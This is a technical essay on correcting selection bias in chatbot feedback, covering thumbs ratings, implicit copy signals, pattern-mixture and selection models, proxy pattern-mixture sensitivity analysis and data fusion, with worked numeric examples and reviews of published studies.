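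Morandi and Viswanathan claim only to test whether a method recovers a known share, and any labels will do for that, including GPT-4's. However, the GPT-4 labels are a poor guide to what real users would think. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that when a model fixed a problem only because a user had pointed it out, language models acting as judges often preferred an answer without the fix.

The assumption that every thumbs-up or thumbs-down agrees with the label is also generous. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people worked with one of six models after reading a landing page that matched, overstated or understated the model's ability. Adjusting for response rates cannot correct for the page's effect, because it changed the ratings themselves.

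As a sensible safeguard, the paper recommends that operators vary the prior centres within plausible limits and conclude that the data are too weak if the answer changes dramatically. The example chatbot's ratings are too weak by this test.

### Reward models trained on copies and clicks

Companies also want to use feedback for training. Developers train chatbots with a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on implicit feedback, meaning actions users take for their own purposes, such as copying an answer. Several of the researchers work at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company.

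Their model of who gives feedback has two hidden yes-or-no variables for each answer: whether the user liked it, and whether the user was disposed to act. The log shows a copy only when both are "yes". An answer that nobody copied could therefore belong to any of three groups:

- liked, but the user was passive
- disliked by a user who would have copied a good answer
- disliked by a passive user

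Thumbs at least include some definite complaints, whereas copying produces none.

The method, ImplicitRM, trains one small network to predict liking and another to predict the disposition to act, both from the text of the prompt and answer. It uses their predictions to estimate the probability that each uncopied answer belongs to each of the three groups, retrains both networks on those probabilities, and repeats. Suppose the networks predict an 80% chance that a user likes an answer and a 30% chance that the user is disposed to act. The chance that the user doesn't copy the answer is 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 76%. If the user doesn't copy it, the probability that they liked it anyway is 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.76, or 74%, and the liking network trains on that figure instead of 0.

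The derivation assumes that, given the text, liking an answer doesn't affect a user's disposition to act, and that users copy only answers they approve of. Under these assumptions, a theorem in the paper shows that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct.

Meeting that condition is as hard as knowing κ. Only the product of the two probabilities can be estimated from copies, and an 80% chance of liking with a 30% chance of acting predicts as many copies as a 30% chance of liking with an 80% chance of acting. If the example chatbot had recorded only thumbs-up, its log would be compatible with any share of good interactions from 2.4% to 100%. Ranking answers is easier, because if users who like an answer are equally likely to copy it whatever the topic, the answers most likely to be copied are also the best liked.

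Wang, Yang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets with known labels, which they split into good and bad at the median. They hid the labels, simulated the copies, and measured how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained (R²).

| Dataset | Uncopied answers treated as disliked | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
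| UltraFeedback (GPT-4 score) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three, although a rival had a smaller average absolute error on the first two. ImplicitRM also gave better results in training. For one chatbot, an AI judge rated 84% of responses to a set of adversarial prompts as safe after training with the simplest reward model, and 93% after training with ImplicitRM.

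The simulated copies leave out most of the selection problem that motivates the paper. Its example is that people copy good factual answers but rarely copy conversational ones, however much they like them. In the simulation, the chance of acting depends only on whether the answer is good, and the researchers then hide or reveal good answers at random until a chosen share have a recorded copy. Every good answer therefore has the same chance of a recorded copy, whether factual or conversational. The results show that ImplicitRM handles missing complaints well, but not that it can distinguish a topic where people are unhappy from one where they seldom copy answers.

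Most other recent work on implicit feedback doesn't model selection. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that mouse movements make reward models much more accurate, in an experiment where workers also stated which answers they preferred. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained models on feedback from users' follow-up messages in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The content of the feedback helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Outside AI, Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, weight comparisons between wines by the inverse of the chance that a customer came across both. They estimate this chance from recorded facts about the wines, so they assume that a customer's tastes don't otherwise affect it.

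### Twenty years of non-random song ratings

Both lines of work grew out of research on recommender systems, which predict how much a user will like a song or film from ratings that users chose to give. In 2005, Marlin, Roweis and Zemel fitted selection models to simulated ratings in *Unsupervised Learning with Non-Ignorable Missing Data* and recovered the true response rates accurately. Doing so was harder with real ratings. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* compares the ratings that 5,400 listeners of an online radio service chose to give with each listener's ratings of ten randomly chosen songs. *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (2009), by Marlin and Zemel, extended the work from predicting ratings to ranking songs.

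The random ratings made it possible to calculate response rates directly. A song had a 1.4% chance of having a rating in the service's records if the listener would give it the lowest score, and a 22.5% chance, 16 times as high, if the listener would give it the top score. The same listeners had said in a survey that they rated songs they hated nearly as often as songs they loved, so a prior based on the survey would have been wrong by an order of magnitude. The listeners may still have answered honestly, because the service played people what they liked and they seldom heard songs they would have hated.

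The radio study also tested informative priors on real data. When the researchers fixed the response rates at values estimated from 400 listeners' random ratings, the average error in predicting other listeners' ratings was 0.71 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.21 for a model that assumed MAR. They then centred a prior on those values and let the model adjust the rates. The predictions were still better than under MAR but didn't approach the accuracy of the fixed rates, even with a very strong prior, apparently because the fitted model treated nearly all the missing ratings as twos.

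Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, replaced the joint model with inverse-probability weights. The weights depend on the score, so calculating them requires the share of all songs that would get each score, which can't be determined from the recorded ratings. To estimate that share, they set aside 5% of the random ratings from the radio study, about 2,700. On the rest, their mean squared error was 0.99, compared with 1.89 without weights and 2.18 for the selection model in *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization with Non-random Missing Data* (2014), which was fitted jointly to the ratings and the missingness. In their simulations, weighting was more accurate than the unweighted average even when the response rates were poorly estimated.

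*Towards Resolving Propensity Contradiction in Offline Recommender Learning* (2019) points out that weighting is unbiased only with the true response rates, and that earlier work had estimated these from a random sample, which most services don't have. The method in *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) still needs a random sample, but uses a small one to correct a model trained on the biased ratings. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes another approach, which sets a limit on how wrong the response rates could be and trains for the worst case within it, but this doesn't guarantee an unbiased result.

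A recommender needs a separate prediction for every user and song, so it makes sense to use a few thousand random ratings to estimate response rates and then apply those rates to hundreds of thousands of ordinary ratings. An evaluator who wants one average for a chatbot can calculate it directly from the share with each outcome, which Schnabel and colleagues take from the random sample.

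## Fitting a pattern-mixture model and translating it into response rates

A pattern-mixture model of the example chatbot needs only one number that the log doesn't contain: the share of good interactions among the 9,460 that nobody rated. Fitting the model takes four steps:

1. Estimate p(R=1), the share of interactions with a rating (5.4%), and p(Y=1|R=1), the share of rated interactions that were good (44.4%).
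2. Choose an identifying restriction, which is an assumption that ties the unrecorded outcomes to recorded ones. It supplies p(Y=1|R=0).
3. Average the two groups, with weights of 5.4% and 94.6%.
4. Change the restriction and see how far the answer moves.

### Shifting the odds of a good interaction

For a yes-or-no outcome, the simplest restriction sets the odds ratio, which is the odds of a good outcome among unrated interactions divided by the odds among rated ones. The chatbot's rated interactions have odds of 240/300, or 0.8. If the odds ratio is 2, the unrated ones have odds of 1.6, so 1.6/2.6 = 61.5% of them are good. The share of all interactions that are good is then 0.024 + 0.946 × 0.615, or 61%.

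The shift, δ, is the logarithm of the odds ratio, so odds ratios of 2 and 1/2 are equal shifts in opposite directions.

| Odds ratio | δ | Good among unrated | Good among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 62% | 61% |
| 5.7 | 1.74 | 82% | 80% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 89% | 86% |

Every odds ratio fits the log perfectly. A ratio of 1 corresponds to MAR. As the ratio falls towards zero or rises without limit, the estimate approaches the worst-case bounds of 2.4% and 97%.

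An evaluator can also start from a decision and work out what odds ratio it requires. If the chatbot must satisfy users in 70% of interactions, it passes only if the odds ratio is at least 3.1. The evaluator can then discuss whether an odds ratio that high is believable, which is easier than discussing its exact value.

Covariates are included by applying the odds ratio within each group. With the example's three topics as the groups, an odds ratio of 1 gives 48%, 2 gives 63%, and 5.7 gives the true 80%.

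A prior distribution can express uncertainty about the missing-to-observed odds ratio. Kaciroti and Raghunathan (2014), in *Bayesian sensitivity analysis of incomplete data*, reanalysed a trial that gave 772 people with raised blood pressure either a drug or a placebo. After four years, 199 of them had no recorded outcome. The researchers gave each arm its own prior for the hypertension odds ratio, centred on values between 0.5 and 1.5. In the case most favourable to the drug, it cut the odds of hypertension by 60%. In the least favourable case, where missing patients were sicker than observed ones on the drug but healthier on the placebo, the reduction was 30%, with a 95% interval that just included no effect. A comparison of two AI models has the same weakness if the missing-to-observed odds ratio differs between them.

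### Restrictions for a three-turn conversation

With several outcomes per conversation, the early ratings carry information about the missing later ones. Suppose a study asks users to rate all three answers in a three-turn conversation. Everyone rates the first answer, some stop after the first or second rating, and nobody who stops starts again. Statisticians call this monotone dropout. In 600 of the conversations, users rated the first answer good:

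| Ratings given | Conversations | Second answer good | Third answer good |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 200 | Unknown | Unknown |
| First and second | 100 | 40 | Unknown |
| All three | 300 | 240 | 246 |

Among users who rated everything, the third answer was good in 90% of conversations with a good second answer and in 50% of those with a bad second answer.

The standard restrictions fill each gap with the outcomes of other users whose earlier ratings were the same. *Nonparametric Pattern-Mixture Models for Inference with Missing Data* calls these users donors. The restrictions differ only in who can be a donor for a missing outcome:

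- **Complete-case missing values:** users who rated every answer
- **Neighbouring-case missing values:** users who rated the answer in question and then stopped
- **Available-case missing values:** everyone who rated the answer in question

Under all three rules, the donors for the last answer in a conversation are the users who rated everything, so the choice of donors matters only for the 200 users who stopped after one rating. An estimated 80% of their second answers were good under the complete-case rule, 40% under the neighbouring-case rule and 70% (280 of 400) under the available-case rule. The choice also affects the estimate for their third answers, which depends on the estimate for their second.

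| Restriction | Second answer good, all 600 | Third answer good, all 600 | Stopped after one rating, if second answer good | Stopped after one rating, if second answer bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-case | 73% | 79% | 36% | 25% |
| Neighbouring-case | 60% | 74% | 22% | 50% |
| Available-case | 70% | 78% | 33% | 33% |

The last two columns show what each restriction implies about users' behaviour. Under the available-case rule, users were equally likely to stop after one rating whether their second answer was good or bad, which is what MAR requires. Molenberghs, Michiels and colleagues (1998) prove in *Monotone missing data and pattern-mixture models* that the available-case restriction and MAR are the same assumption whenever dropout is monotone. The other two restrictions are usually MNAR. An evaluator who thinks that users stop rating because they are losing patience might prefer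 the neighbouring-case rule, since it treats the users who stopped earliest like those who stopped next.

The equivalence fails when users skip an answer and rate a later one, which is common with thumbs ratings. Suppose some users rate only the first of two answers, some only the second, and some both. Under MAR, the chance of rating only the second answer can depend on how good that answer was. If it does, the second answers of users who rated both are a distorted sample and can't represent those of users who rated only the first. Molenberghs, Michiels and colleagues show that MAR and the natural extension of the available-case rule then agree only if the data are MCAR. The complete-case rule still works with skipped answers, although few users may have rated everything. With other donor rules, the evaluator must choose an order for filling the gaps.

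Some restrictions use no donors. For example, the course notes *Pattern Mixture Models* describe fitting a separate straight line over time to each dropout group and extending it. If users who stopped after two answers had average scores of 70 then 60, extending the line gives an average third score of 50, even if everyone else's scores stayed at 80. The method needs at least two scores from every user, and the data can't show whether the decline would have continued.

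The notes recommend multiple imputation for calculating standard errors. The evaluator fits a model to each group's recorded outcomes, draws plausible parameter values, and uses the chosen restriction to draw random values for the missing outcomes. Repeating this gives several completed datasets. The final standard error combines the sampling error within each dataset with the variation between them. It doesn't include uncertainty about whether the restriction is correct.

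When each interaction can receive only one thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, the only donors are the rated interactions. All three rules then reduce to MAR and give 44%, so an evaluator who doubts MAR has to choose a shift.

### Using a proxy to suggest the size of the shift

The proxy pattern-mixture model uses covariates to suggest how large the shift might be. Andridge and Little proposed it in 2011 for averages of continuous outcomes and extended it to proportions in 2020. The version for proportions works with a latent satisfaction score, U, which is above zero when Y is 1. It has five steps:

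1. Among rated interactions, fit a probit regression that predicts Y from the covariates. The proxy, X, is the weighted sum of covariates in this regression.
2. Estimate the correlation r between X and U among rated interactions. This is the strength of the proxy.
3. Subtract the proxy's average among rated interactions from its average among unrated ones, and divide by its standard deviation among rated ones. When ratings are rare, the average over all interactions can replace the average over unrated ones.
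4. Choose a value of φ between 0 and 1, and shift the average of U among unrated interactions by the gap from step 3 times a multiplier:

   [φ + (1 − φ)r] / [φr + (1 − φ)]

5. Convert the shifted average into a share of good interactions, and combine it with the rated share.

The parameter φ describes how much the decision to rate depends on satisfaction, U, rather than on the proxy, X. The data contain no information about φ. The model assumes that the chance of a rating depends on (1 − φ)X + φU, after rescaling X to have the same spread as U, and possibly on other things unrelated to both. Of the two, the decision depends only on the proxy when φ is 0, which makes the data MAR, and only on satisfaction when φ is 1.

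The multiplier is r at φ = 0, 1 at φ = 0.5, and 1/r at φ = 1. A strong proxy with r = 0.8 gives multipliers from 0.8 to 1.25, while a weak one with r = 0.2 gives multipliers from 0.2 to 5. If users decide whether to rate based on topic, and topic barely predicts satisfaction, then a difference in topic between rated and unrated interactions implies almost no difference in satisfaction. But if they decide based on satisfaction, a weak proxy reflects only a small part of the difference, so the true gap in satisfaction is much larger than the gap in the proxy.

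In the running example, topic is the only covariate and its strength is about 0.4. Factual questions, the worst topic, make up 29% of ratings but only 20% of traffic, so the proxy's average is 0.24 standard deviations higher among unrated interactions than among rated ones. The estimated share of good interactions is 48% at φ = 0, which matches the estimate from assuming MAR within topics, 54% at φ = 0.5 and about 75% at φ = 1. The true share, 80%, is outside this range, even though users in the example decide whether to rate purely on satisfaction, as φ = 1 assumes. The model treats X and U as normally distributed, but here X takes only three values, and the response rate drops abruptly from 15% for dissatisfied users to 3% for satisfied ones. The 75% also depends on a formula that adjusts the spread of U among unrated interactions, and would be about 67% without it.

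Researchers often report the results as an index of bias, the recorded average minus the model's estimate at a given φ. For the chatbot, the index is −4 percentage points at φ = 0, −9 at φ = 0.5 and about −31 at φ = 1. The actual error in the recorded average is −36 points.

The proxy is a weighted sum of the covariates, so its mean and variance can be computed from their means, variances and covariances. The evaluator therefore needs individual records only for rated interactions. This would suit Arena's public votes, which come without the conversations in which nobody voted. If Arena published how often each combination of topic and language occurs in all its traffic, an outsider could fit the model without seeing any unpublished conversation. West, Little and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples*, contrast this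 with Heckman's selection model, which needs individual covariate records for the unselected cases. They also extend the bias indices to regression coefficients, such as the effect of answer length on satisfaction. This extension also requires a covariate that helps to predict the outcome but isn't in the regression.

If the covariates indicate the wrong direction of selection bias, the model fails and its output doesn't show it. Suppose the chatbot did best on writing questions and had large rating buttons under those answers but tiny ones elsewhere. Rated interactions would then score above average on the proxy, and every value of φ would lower the estimate, even if annoyed users were still more likely to rate within each topic.

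The range can also be misleadingly narrow. If the proxy has the same average and spread in both groups, the model has no difference to multiply, and the range shrinks to a point. *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model* (Andridge, Song and West, 2025) tested a version of the model for clinical trials on simulated populations of 5,000, with 200 people in each trial. When people joined the trial because of an unmeasured trait unrelated to the covariates, only 34% to 48% of the 95% intervals contained the true treatment effect with a moderately strong proxy. When measured covariates also affected who joined, coverage was about 95% or higher, provided the analyst correctly assumed which arm's outcome drove the selection.

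### A test on COVID-19 vaccine surveys

Two very large surveys in the United States offer a test on real data. In early 2021 the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey collected about 75,000 responses per wave, with a response rate of around 7%. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 a week, but on a typical day only 0.5% to 1.5% of the people invited took part. Both asked respondents whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Compared with later figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Census survey overestimated uptake by 14 percentage points in May 2021, and the Facebook survey overestimated it by 17, even though the Facebook survey's confidence intervals were too narrow to see on a chart.

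In *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias*, Andridge (2023) suspected that people who opposed vaccination were less likely to answer. She built a proxy from age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, and took the population averages from a separate Census Bureau survey. The proxy's strength was about 0.25 in the first weeks, when few groups were eligible for a vaccine, and later rose to slightly above 0.5. She treated every value of φ from 0 to 1 as equally likely instead of choosing one.

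The resulting 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in every wave of both surveys, while the surveys' own intervals contained it only in the first two Census waves. The model also got the direction of the error right every time. Setting φ to 0.5 gave estimates close to the truth in every wave of the Facebook survey. For the Census survey, it overcorrected in the early waves but was very close in the last two. At φ = 0, the Census estimates were almost the same as the published ones because the survey's weights already used the same demographic facts. Those facts gave a useful range only when combined with an MNAR assumption.

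This is good evidence that the method can work, but the waves are closer to two successes than to dozens because they repeat the same question in the same two surveys. Andridge also knew the size and direction of the error before she started, and the demographic facts predicted vaccination moderately well and indicated the direction of the error correctly. For vaccine hesitancy, which has no official benchmark, the intervals were about 40 points wide for the Census survey and 30 for the Facebook one.

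Chatbot covariates may be weaker or stronger predictors than demographics. Topic and language alone might predict satisfaction poorly, while the full text of a conversation could do much better. An evaluator can measure the proxy's strength from the rated interactions before deciding whether the method is worthwhile. A strong proxy doesn't solve every problem. In earlier work on pre-election polls, Andridge had proxies with strengths of 0.9 or more, but data describing the population of likely voters were hard to find.

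### Tukey's factorisation and the same assumption in both forms

A restriction on unrated outcomes always implies something about response rates. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(y, R=0) = p(y) p(R=0|y)

p(y, R=1) = p(y) p(R=1|y)

Dividing the first line by the second removes p(y), the unknown distribution of all outcomes. Rearranging gives

p(y|R=0) = p(y|R=1) × [p(R=0|y) / p(R=1|y)] × [p(R=1) / p(R=0)]

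Reweighting the rated outcomes by their odds of being unrated therefore gives the distribution of the unrated outcomes. This is the core of Tukey's factorisation, which combines the distribution of the recorded outcomes with the response rule.

In the example, the odds that a good interaction goes unrated are 0.97/0.03 = 32.3, and the odds for a bad one are 0.85/0.15 = 5.67. Each thumbs-up therefore represents 32.3 unrated good interactions, and each thumbs-down represents 5.67 unrated bad ones. Multiplying these odds by the 240 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down ratings gives 7,760 good and 1,700 bad interactions, the true numbers in the unrated column.

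The ratio of the two weights is (0.97/0.03)/(0.85/0.15) = 5.7, the unrated-to-rated odds ratio from the first table. In the pattern-mixture model, this means the odds of a good outcome are 5.7 times as high among unrated interactions as among rated ones. In the selection model, it means the odds of going unrated are 5.7 times as high for good interactions as for bad ones. Kaciroti and Raghunathan show that these two odds ratios are equal for yes-or-no outcomes in general.

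It differs slightly from the response ratio κ, which compares probabilities instead of odds. If g and b are the response rates for good and bad interactions, then

odds ratio = κ × (1 − g)/(1 − b)

| Odds ratio | Good interactions rated | Bad interactions rated | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 7.6% | 1.9 |
| 5.7 | 3.0% | 15% | 5 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 22% | 8 |

κ and the odds ratio are close when response rates are low, but they can be far apart when response rates are high. If users rated half of the good interactions and 90% of the bad ones, κ would be 1.8 and the odds ratio would be 9.

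For outcomes with more than two values, the usual simplification is exponential tilting, which estimates the distribution of unrated outcomes by multiplying the share of rated outcomes at each value y by e^(δy) and rescaling the shares to total 100%. This corresponds to a logistic selection model in which each extra point on the scale multiplies the odds of being unrated by e^δ. Suppose 40% of a chatbot's ratings are one star, 10% each are two, three and four stars, and 30% are five stars, for an average of 2.8. If each extra star doubles the odds of being unrated, the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the unrated interactions would have averaged 4.4 stars.

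Tilting a normal distribution moves its average and leaves its spread unchanged. If satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 20, and unrated scores average 10 points more than rated ones, each 20-point increase in score multiplies the odds of being unrated by about 1.65. If the two groups also have different spreads, the implied selection model includes the square of the score, so the response rate can rise over part of the scale and fall over the rest. An evaluator who chose the two spreads separately may not have intended this.

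With Tukey's factorisation, the evaluator can model the rated outcomes once and then vary the response rule. Franks, D'Amour and Feller (2019), in *Flexible sensitivity analysis for observational studies without observable implications*, adapt this approach to studies of cause and effect. They warn that in many other models, changing the untestable assumption also changes how well the model fits the recorded data. An analyst may then mistake a poor fit for evidence about the missing outcomes.

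Franks and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a reanalysis of protein measurements, about 34% of which were missing, mostly for scarce proteins. In a standard selection model, all the values, recorded or not, were assumed to follow a log-normal distribution. This model fitted the recorded values visibly badly and gave an estimate of 6.84 for the average log abundance. With a flexible model of the recorded values and a prior on the response rule, the estimate was 7.42, with a 95% interval from 7.18 to 7.73. Nobody knows the true average, so 7.42 may not be closer to it, but the second model at least fits the values that researchers could check.

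Like inverse-probability weighting, the factorisation requires positivity, meaning that every outcome that occurs has some chance of being rated. Very small response rates are also a problem. In simulations, Franks and colleagues found that estimates became unstable when part of the outcome range was almost never recorded, even though the analysis used the correct response rule. A larger sample only partly helped. A general pattern-mixture model can still include an outcome that nobody rates, because the evaluator can assume that, say, 5% of unrated interactions had that outcome. That figure has to come from outside the ratings.

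### Turning φ into response rates

The parameter φ runs from 0 to 1, but it is hard to tell whether a value of 0.5 is large. *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model* (Yiadom and Andridge, 2024) solves this by deriving the selection model that each φ implies for a continuous outcome. If the proxy has the same spread among respondents and non-respondents, a single odds ratio describes how the outcome affects response. Otherwise the selection model also contains squared and interaction terms.

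Yiadom and Andridge apply this to a score for depression and anxiety in the Household Pulse Survey, which runs from 0 to 12 and was missing for 17.7% of respondents. The proxy's strength was only 0.28. At φ = 1, the model implied that about half of people with a score of 10 and three quarters of those with a score of 12 had no recorded score, which they consider too extreme. At φ = 0.75, the share with no recorded score was still just under half for the highest scores, and they suggest 0.75 as a reasonable upper limit. Close to φ = 1, the effect reversed at the bottom of the scale, where a slightly worse score made a response more likely.

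More generally, they warn that values of φ above 0.5 often imply unrealistic behaviour. That warning doesn't apply to the example chatbot. Its estimate of about 75% at φ = 1 implies that users rate 3% of good interactions and 12% of bad ones, a κ of just under 4. Many operators would find that ratio ordinary, and the true κ is higher. The two cases differ mainly in the size of the shift, which at φ = 1 is the proxy gap divided by the proxy's strength. The shift is about 1.1 standard deviations for the depression scores and 0.6 for the chatbot. An evaluator should therefore set the limit on φ by checking the implied response rates in each dataset. A fixed cap of 0.75 would have moved the chatbot's range even further from the truth.

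### Which form is easier to judge?

The selection form has the advantage of describing behaviour, which people who know the users can often estimate. Impossible or absurd assumptions are also easier to spot when they are stated as response rates. *Pattern Mixture Models* points out that the response behaviour implied by a pattern-mixture model is generally hard to see. Franks and colleagues add that the missing outcomes may not resemble a shifted or stretched copy of the recorded ones, although analysts often model them that way.

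The pattern-mixture form has the advantage that its one assumption is about interactions in the log. An evaluator can read some unrated conversations to judge whether 82% of them could really be good, and could later replace the assumption with new labels. The calculation is also more dependable. Molenberghs, Michiels and colleagues accept the criticism that selection models for MNAR dropout often have very flat likelihoods, so the software may return a precise-looking answer that the data barely support. With a pattern-mixture model, the lack of data is obvious because the evaluator has to enter the missing number.

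Molenberghs, Michiels and colleagues consider a general debate about the two forms unhelpful and would choose between them according to the research question. They find a selection model the obvious choice for an average over everyone and a pattern-mixture model the obvious choice for separate results by dropout group. When each interaction has only one thumb rating, the choice matters little because either form gives both the overall average and the average for each group.

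An evaluator should state the assumption in whichever form the available knowledge supports and then translate it into the other, because an assumption can look cautious in one form and bold in the other. A limit of 10 percentage points on the difference between rated and unrated interactions sounds generous to an evaluator who distrusts MAR. For the chatbot, it means users are at most 1.5 times as likely to rate a bad interaction as a good one. A κ of 5 may sound moderate to someone who knows the users, but it means 82% of unrated interactions are good when only 44% of rated ones are. If either version seems implausible, the evaluator should revise the assumption before reporting an estimate.

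## Combining a biased dataset with a second dataset

An operator who has no good guess at κ may try to estimate it from another dataset, such as a study of an earlier model in which every interaction has a label. This works only if the quantity carried over is the same in both datasets. Which quantity is carried over depends on whether the operator uses a selection model or a pattern-mixture model.

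### What has to be the same in both datasets

Selection-style fusion applies the first dataset's response probabilities, p(R|Y,X), to the second dataset. The evaluator learns from the first dataset that users rate bad interactions five times as often as good ones, and assumes the same ratio (κ = 5) in the second. Pattern-mixture-style fusion instead applies the first dataset's distribution of outcomes among unrated interactions, p(Y|X,R=0). The evaluator learns that 82% of unrated interactions in the first dataset were good, and assumes the same percentage for those in the second.

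Suppose the example chatbot switches to a new model and handles another 10,000 interactions. The new model's answers are good just as often as the old one's, but its mistakes are milder, so κ falls to 3. Users give it 240 thumbs-up and 180 thumbs-down. With the old κ of 5, the estimated share of good interactions is 5/(5 + 180/240), or 87%. With the correct κ it is 80%, the same as before, so an operator who kept the old κ would wrongly report a seven-point improvement.

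| New model | True share good | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Estimate if κ = 5 carries over | Estimate if 82% of unrated are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same quality, κ falls to 3 | 80% | 240 | 180 | 87% | 81% |
| Better quality, κ stays at 5 | 90% | 270 | 150 | 90% | 81% |

Carrying over the outcomes works well in the top row, where quality hasn't changed. It fails in the bottom row because about 96% of interactions are unrated, so nearly the whole estimate comes from the old model. That makes the method a poor choice for an operator who wants to know whether a new model is better. Carrying over response behaviour can detect an improvement, but it can also show one when quality hasn't improved.

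An evaluator might instead carry over the unrated-to-rated odds ratio of 5.7, which looks like a pattern-mixture assumption. For the new model in the top row, this again gives 87%, because the odds ratio is equivalent to an assumption about response behaviour.

Carrying over both response rates, 3% and 15%, rather than just their ratio allows a partial check on whether the rates have changed. In the top row, 240 thumbs-up would represent 8,000 good interactions and 180 thumbs-down would represent 1,200 bad ones. That makes 9,200 interactions, 800 fewer than the log contains. But the standard error of this total is about 520 even if the old rates are exact, so the shortfall isn't clear evidence of a change. The same percentage shortfall would be clear evidence with ten times the traffic.

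The overall κ can differ between two datasets because the distribution of a covariate such as topic differs, even if users behave the same way within each topic. It is safer to carry over a separate κ for each topic, if the first dataset is large enough to estimate them.

### A second dataset without outcomes

We can learn either p(R|Y,X) or p(Y|X,R=0) from a second dataset only if it contains outcomes. But the fusion method of Wang and colleagues needs only a related variable, M, in the second (auxiliary) dataset.

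Some records in the primary dataset lack both Y and M, for reasons that may depend on the missing values. Both datasets have complete covariates X. The aim is to estimate the average of Y in the primary population. The right-hand column below is an illustration and doesn't come from the paper.

| | Hospitalisation study | Chatbot illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Primary dataset | New York COVID-19 cases, March 2020 | Log that keeps the text of rated interactions only |
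| Auxiliary dataset | New York COVID-19 cases, March 2023 | Interactions whose users let the operator keep the text, without ratings |
| Y | Whether the patient was in hospital | Whether the user was satisfied |
| M | Race | Whether an automatic judge approves the answer |
| X | County | Topic |
| R in the primary dataset | Whether the record includes Y and M | Whether the user rated the interaction |

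The automatic judge is a language model that reads each answer and approves or rejects it. It can't score unrated interactions in the primary log because the log doesn't include their text.

Two assumptions apply throughout:

1. In the auxiliary dataset, M is missing at random given X.
2. Among cases with the same X, M has the same distribution in both datasets.

For the chatbot, assumption 2 means that within each topic, the judge would approve the same share of answers in the consenting users' interactions as in the whole log. The assumption would fail if people who agree to storage ask easier questions. It is weaker than assuming equal response behaviour or equal satisfaction, but the operator can't check it without the text missing from the log.

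Suppose the judge approves 90% of the answers that satisfy users and 30% of those that don't. Leaving topics aside, the running example becomes:

| | Rated good | Rated bad | Unrated | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 216 | 90 | 7,494 | 7,800 |
| Judge rejects | 24 | 210 | 1,966 | 2,200 |

An operator that kept all the text could run the judge on every interaction and fill in the unrated column directly. One that kept only the rated text can get it by subtraction. The auxiliary data show that the judge approves 78% of answers, which implies 7,800 approvals in the log. The judge approved 306 of the rated answers, so it would have approved 7,494 of the unrated ones. Wang and colleagues write this step as

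p(M, R=0|X) in primary = p(M|X) in auxiliary − p(M, R=1|X) in primary

The table still doesn't show how many unrated interactions were good. Wang and colleagues give two theorems for finding this number, under different assumptions about why outcomes are missing.

### If the related variable drives the ratings

The first theorem adds a third assumption: in the primary dataset, among cases with the same X and M, the chance of a record is unrelated to Y. The average outcome is then

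E(Y) = E[ E( E(Y|X, M, R=1, primary) | X, R=1, auxiliary ) | primary ]

The formula takes three steps, working from the inside out:

1. Among rated interactions, find the share that are good for each verdict. It is 216/306, or 70.6%, when the judge approves and 24/234, or 10.3%, when it rejects.
2. Average these shares using how common each verdict is in the auxiliary data. This gives 0.78 × 70.6% + 0.22 × 10.3%, or 57%.
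3. If there are topics, do this within each topic and weight the results by the primary log's traffic.

The result, 57%, is better than the raw 44% but far below the true 80%, because satisfaction directly affects whether users in the example leave a rating. The theorem would apply to a product that asks for a rating more often when the judge rejects an answer, provided that satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond to the request.

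If the judge could score every interaction, the third assumption would be MAR with the verdict as a covariate. The theorem allows the same correction even when the verdict and the rating are both missing.

Mathur, Seaman and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating conditional means under missingness-not-at-random with incomplete auxiliary variables*, arrive at a formula of the same shape for a single dataset. Complete cases show how the outcome depends on the auxiliary variables (here, the verdict), and everyone with recorded auxiliary variables shows how common their values are. For a chatbot with complete covariates, the formula is correct under two conditions:

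- Among interactions with the same topic and verdict, rated ones are as good on average as all of them.
- If the chance of recording an auxiliary variable depends on its value within a topic, that variable doesn't help to predict satisfaction once the topic and the other auxiliary variables are known.

Random audits meet the second condition automatically. If the judge is expensive, the operator can run it on a random tenth of all interactions, rated and unrated, and no longer needs to assume that two populations match. Running it only on conversations that seem to have gone badly would violate the condition. Mathur and colleagues give the same warning about hospital audits that begin when someone suspects poor care.

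Their paper also explains why an evaluator shouldn't add a partly recorded judge score to the log and use standard MAR software. They prove that data that are MNAR without the incomplete variables generally remain MNAR when those variables are added. The proof assumes that every pattern of missing values can occur and that a variable's link to missingness doesn't vanish in particular subgroups. When the covariates are complete and the outcome isn't, MAR estimates from such data converge to the wrong value, except by coincidence.

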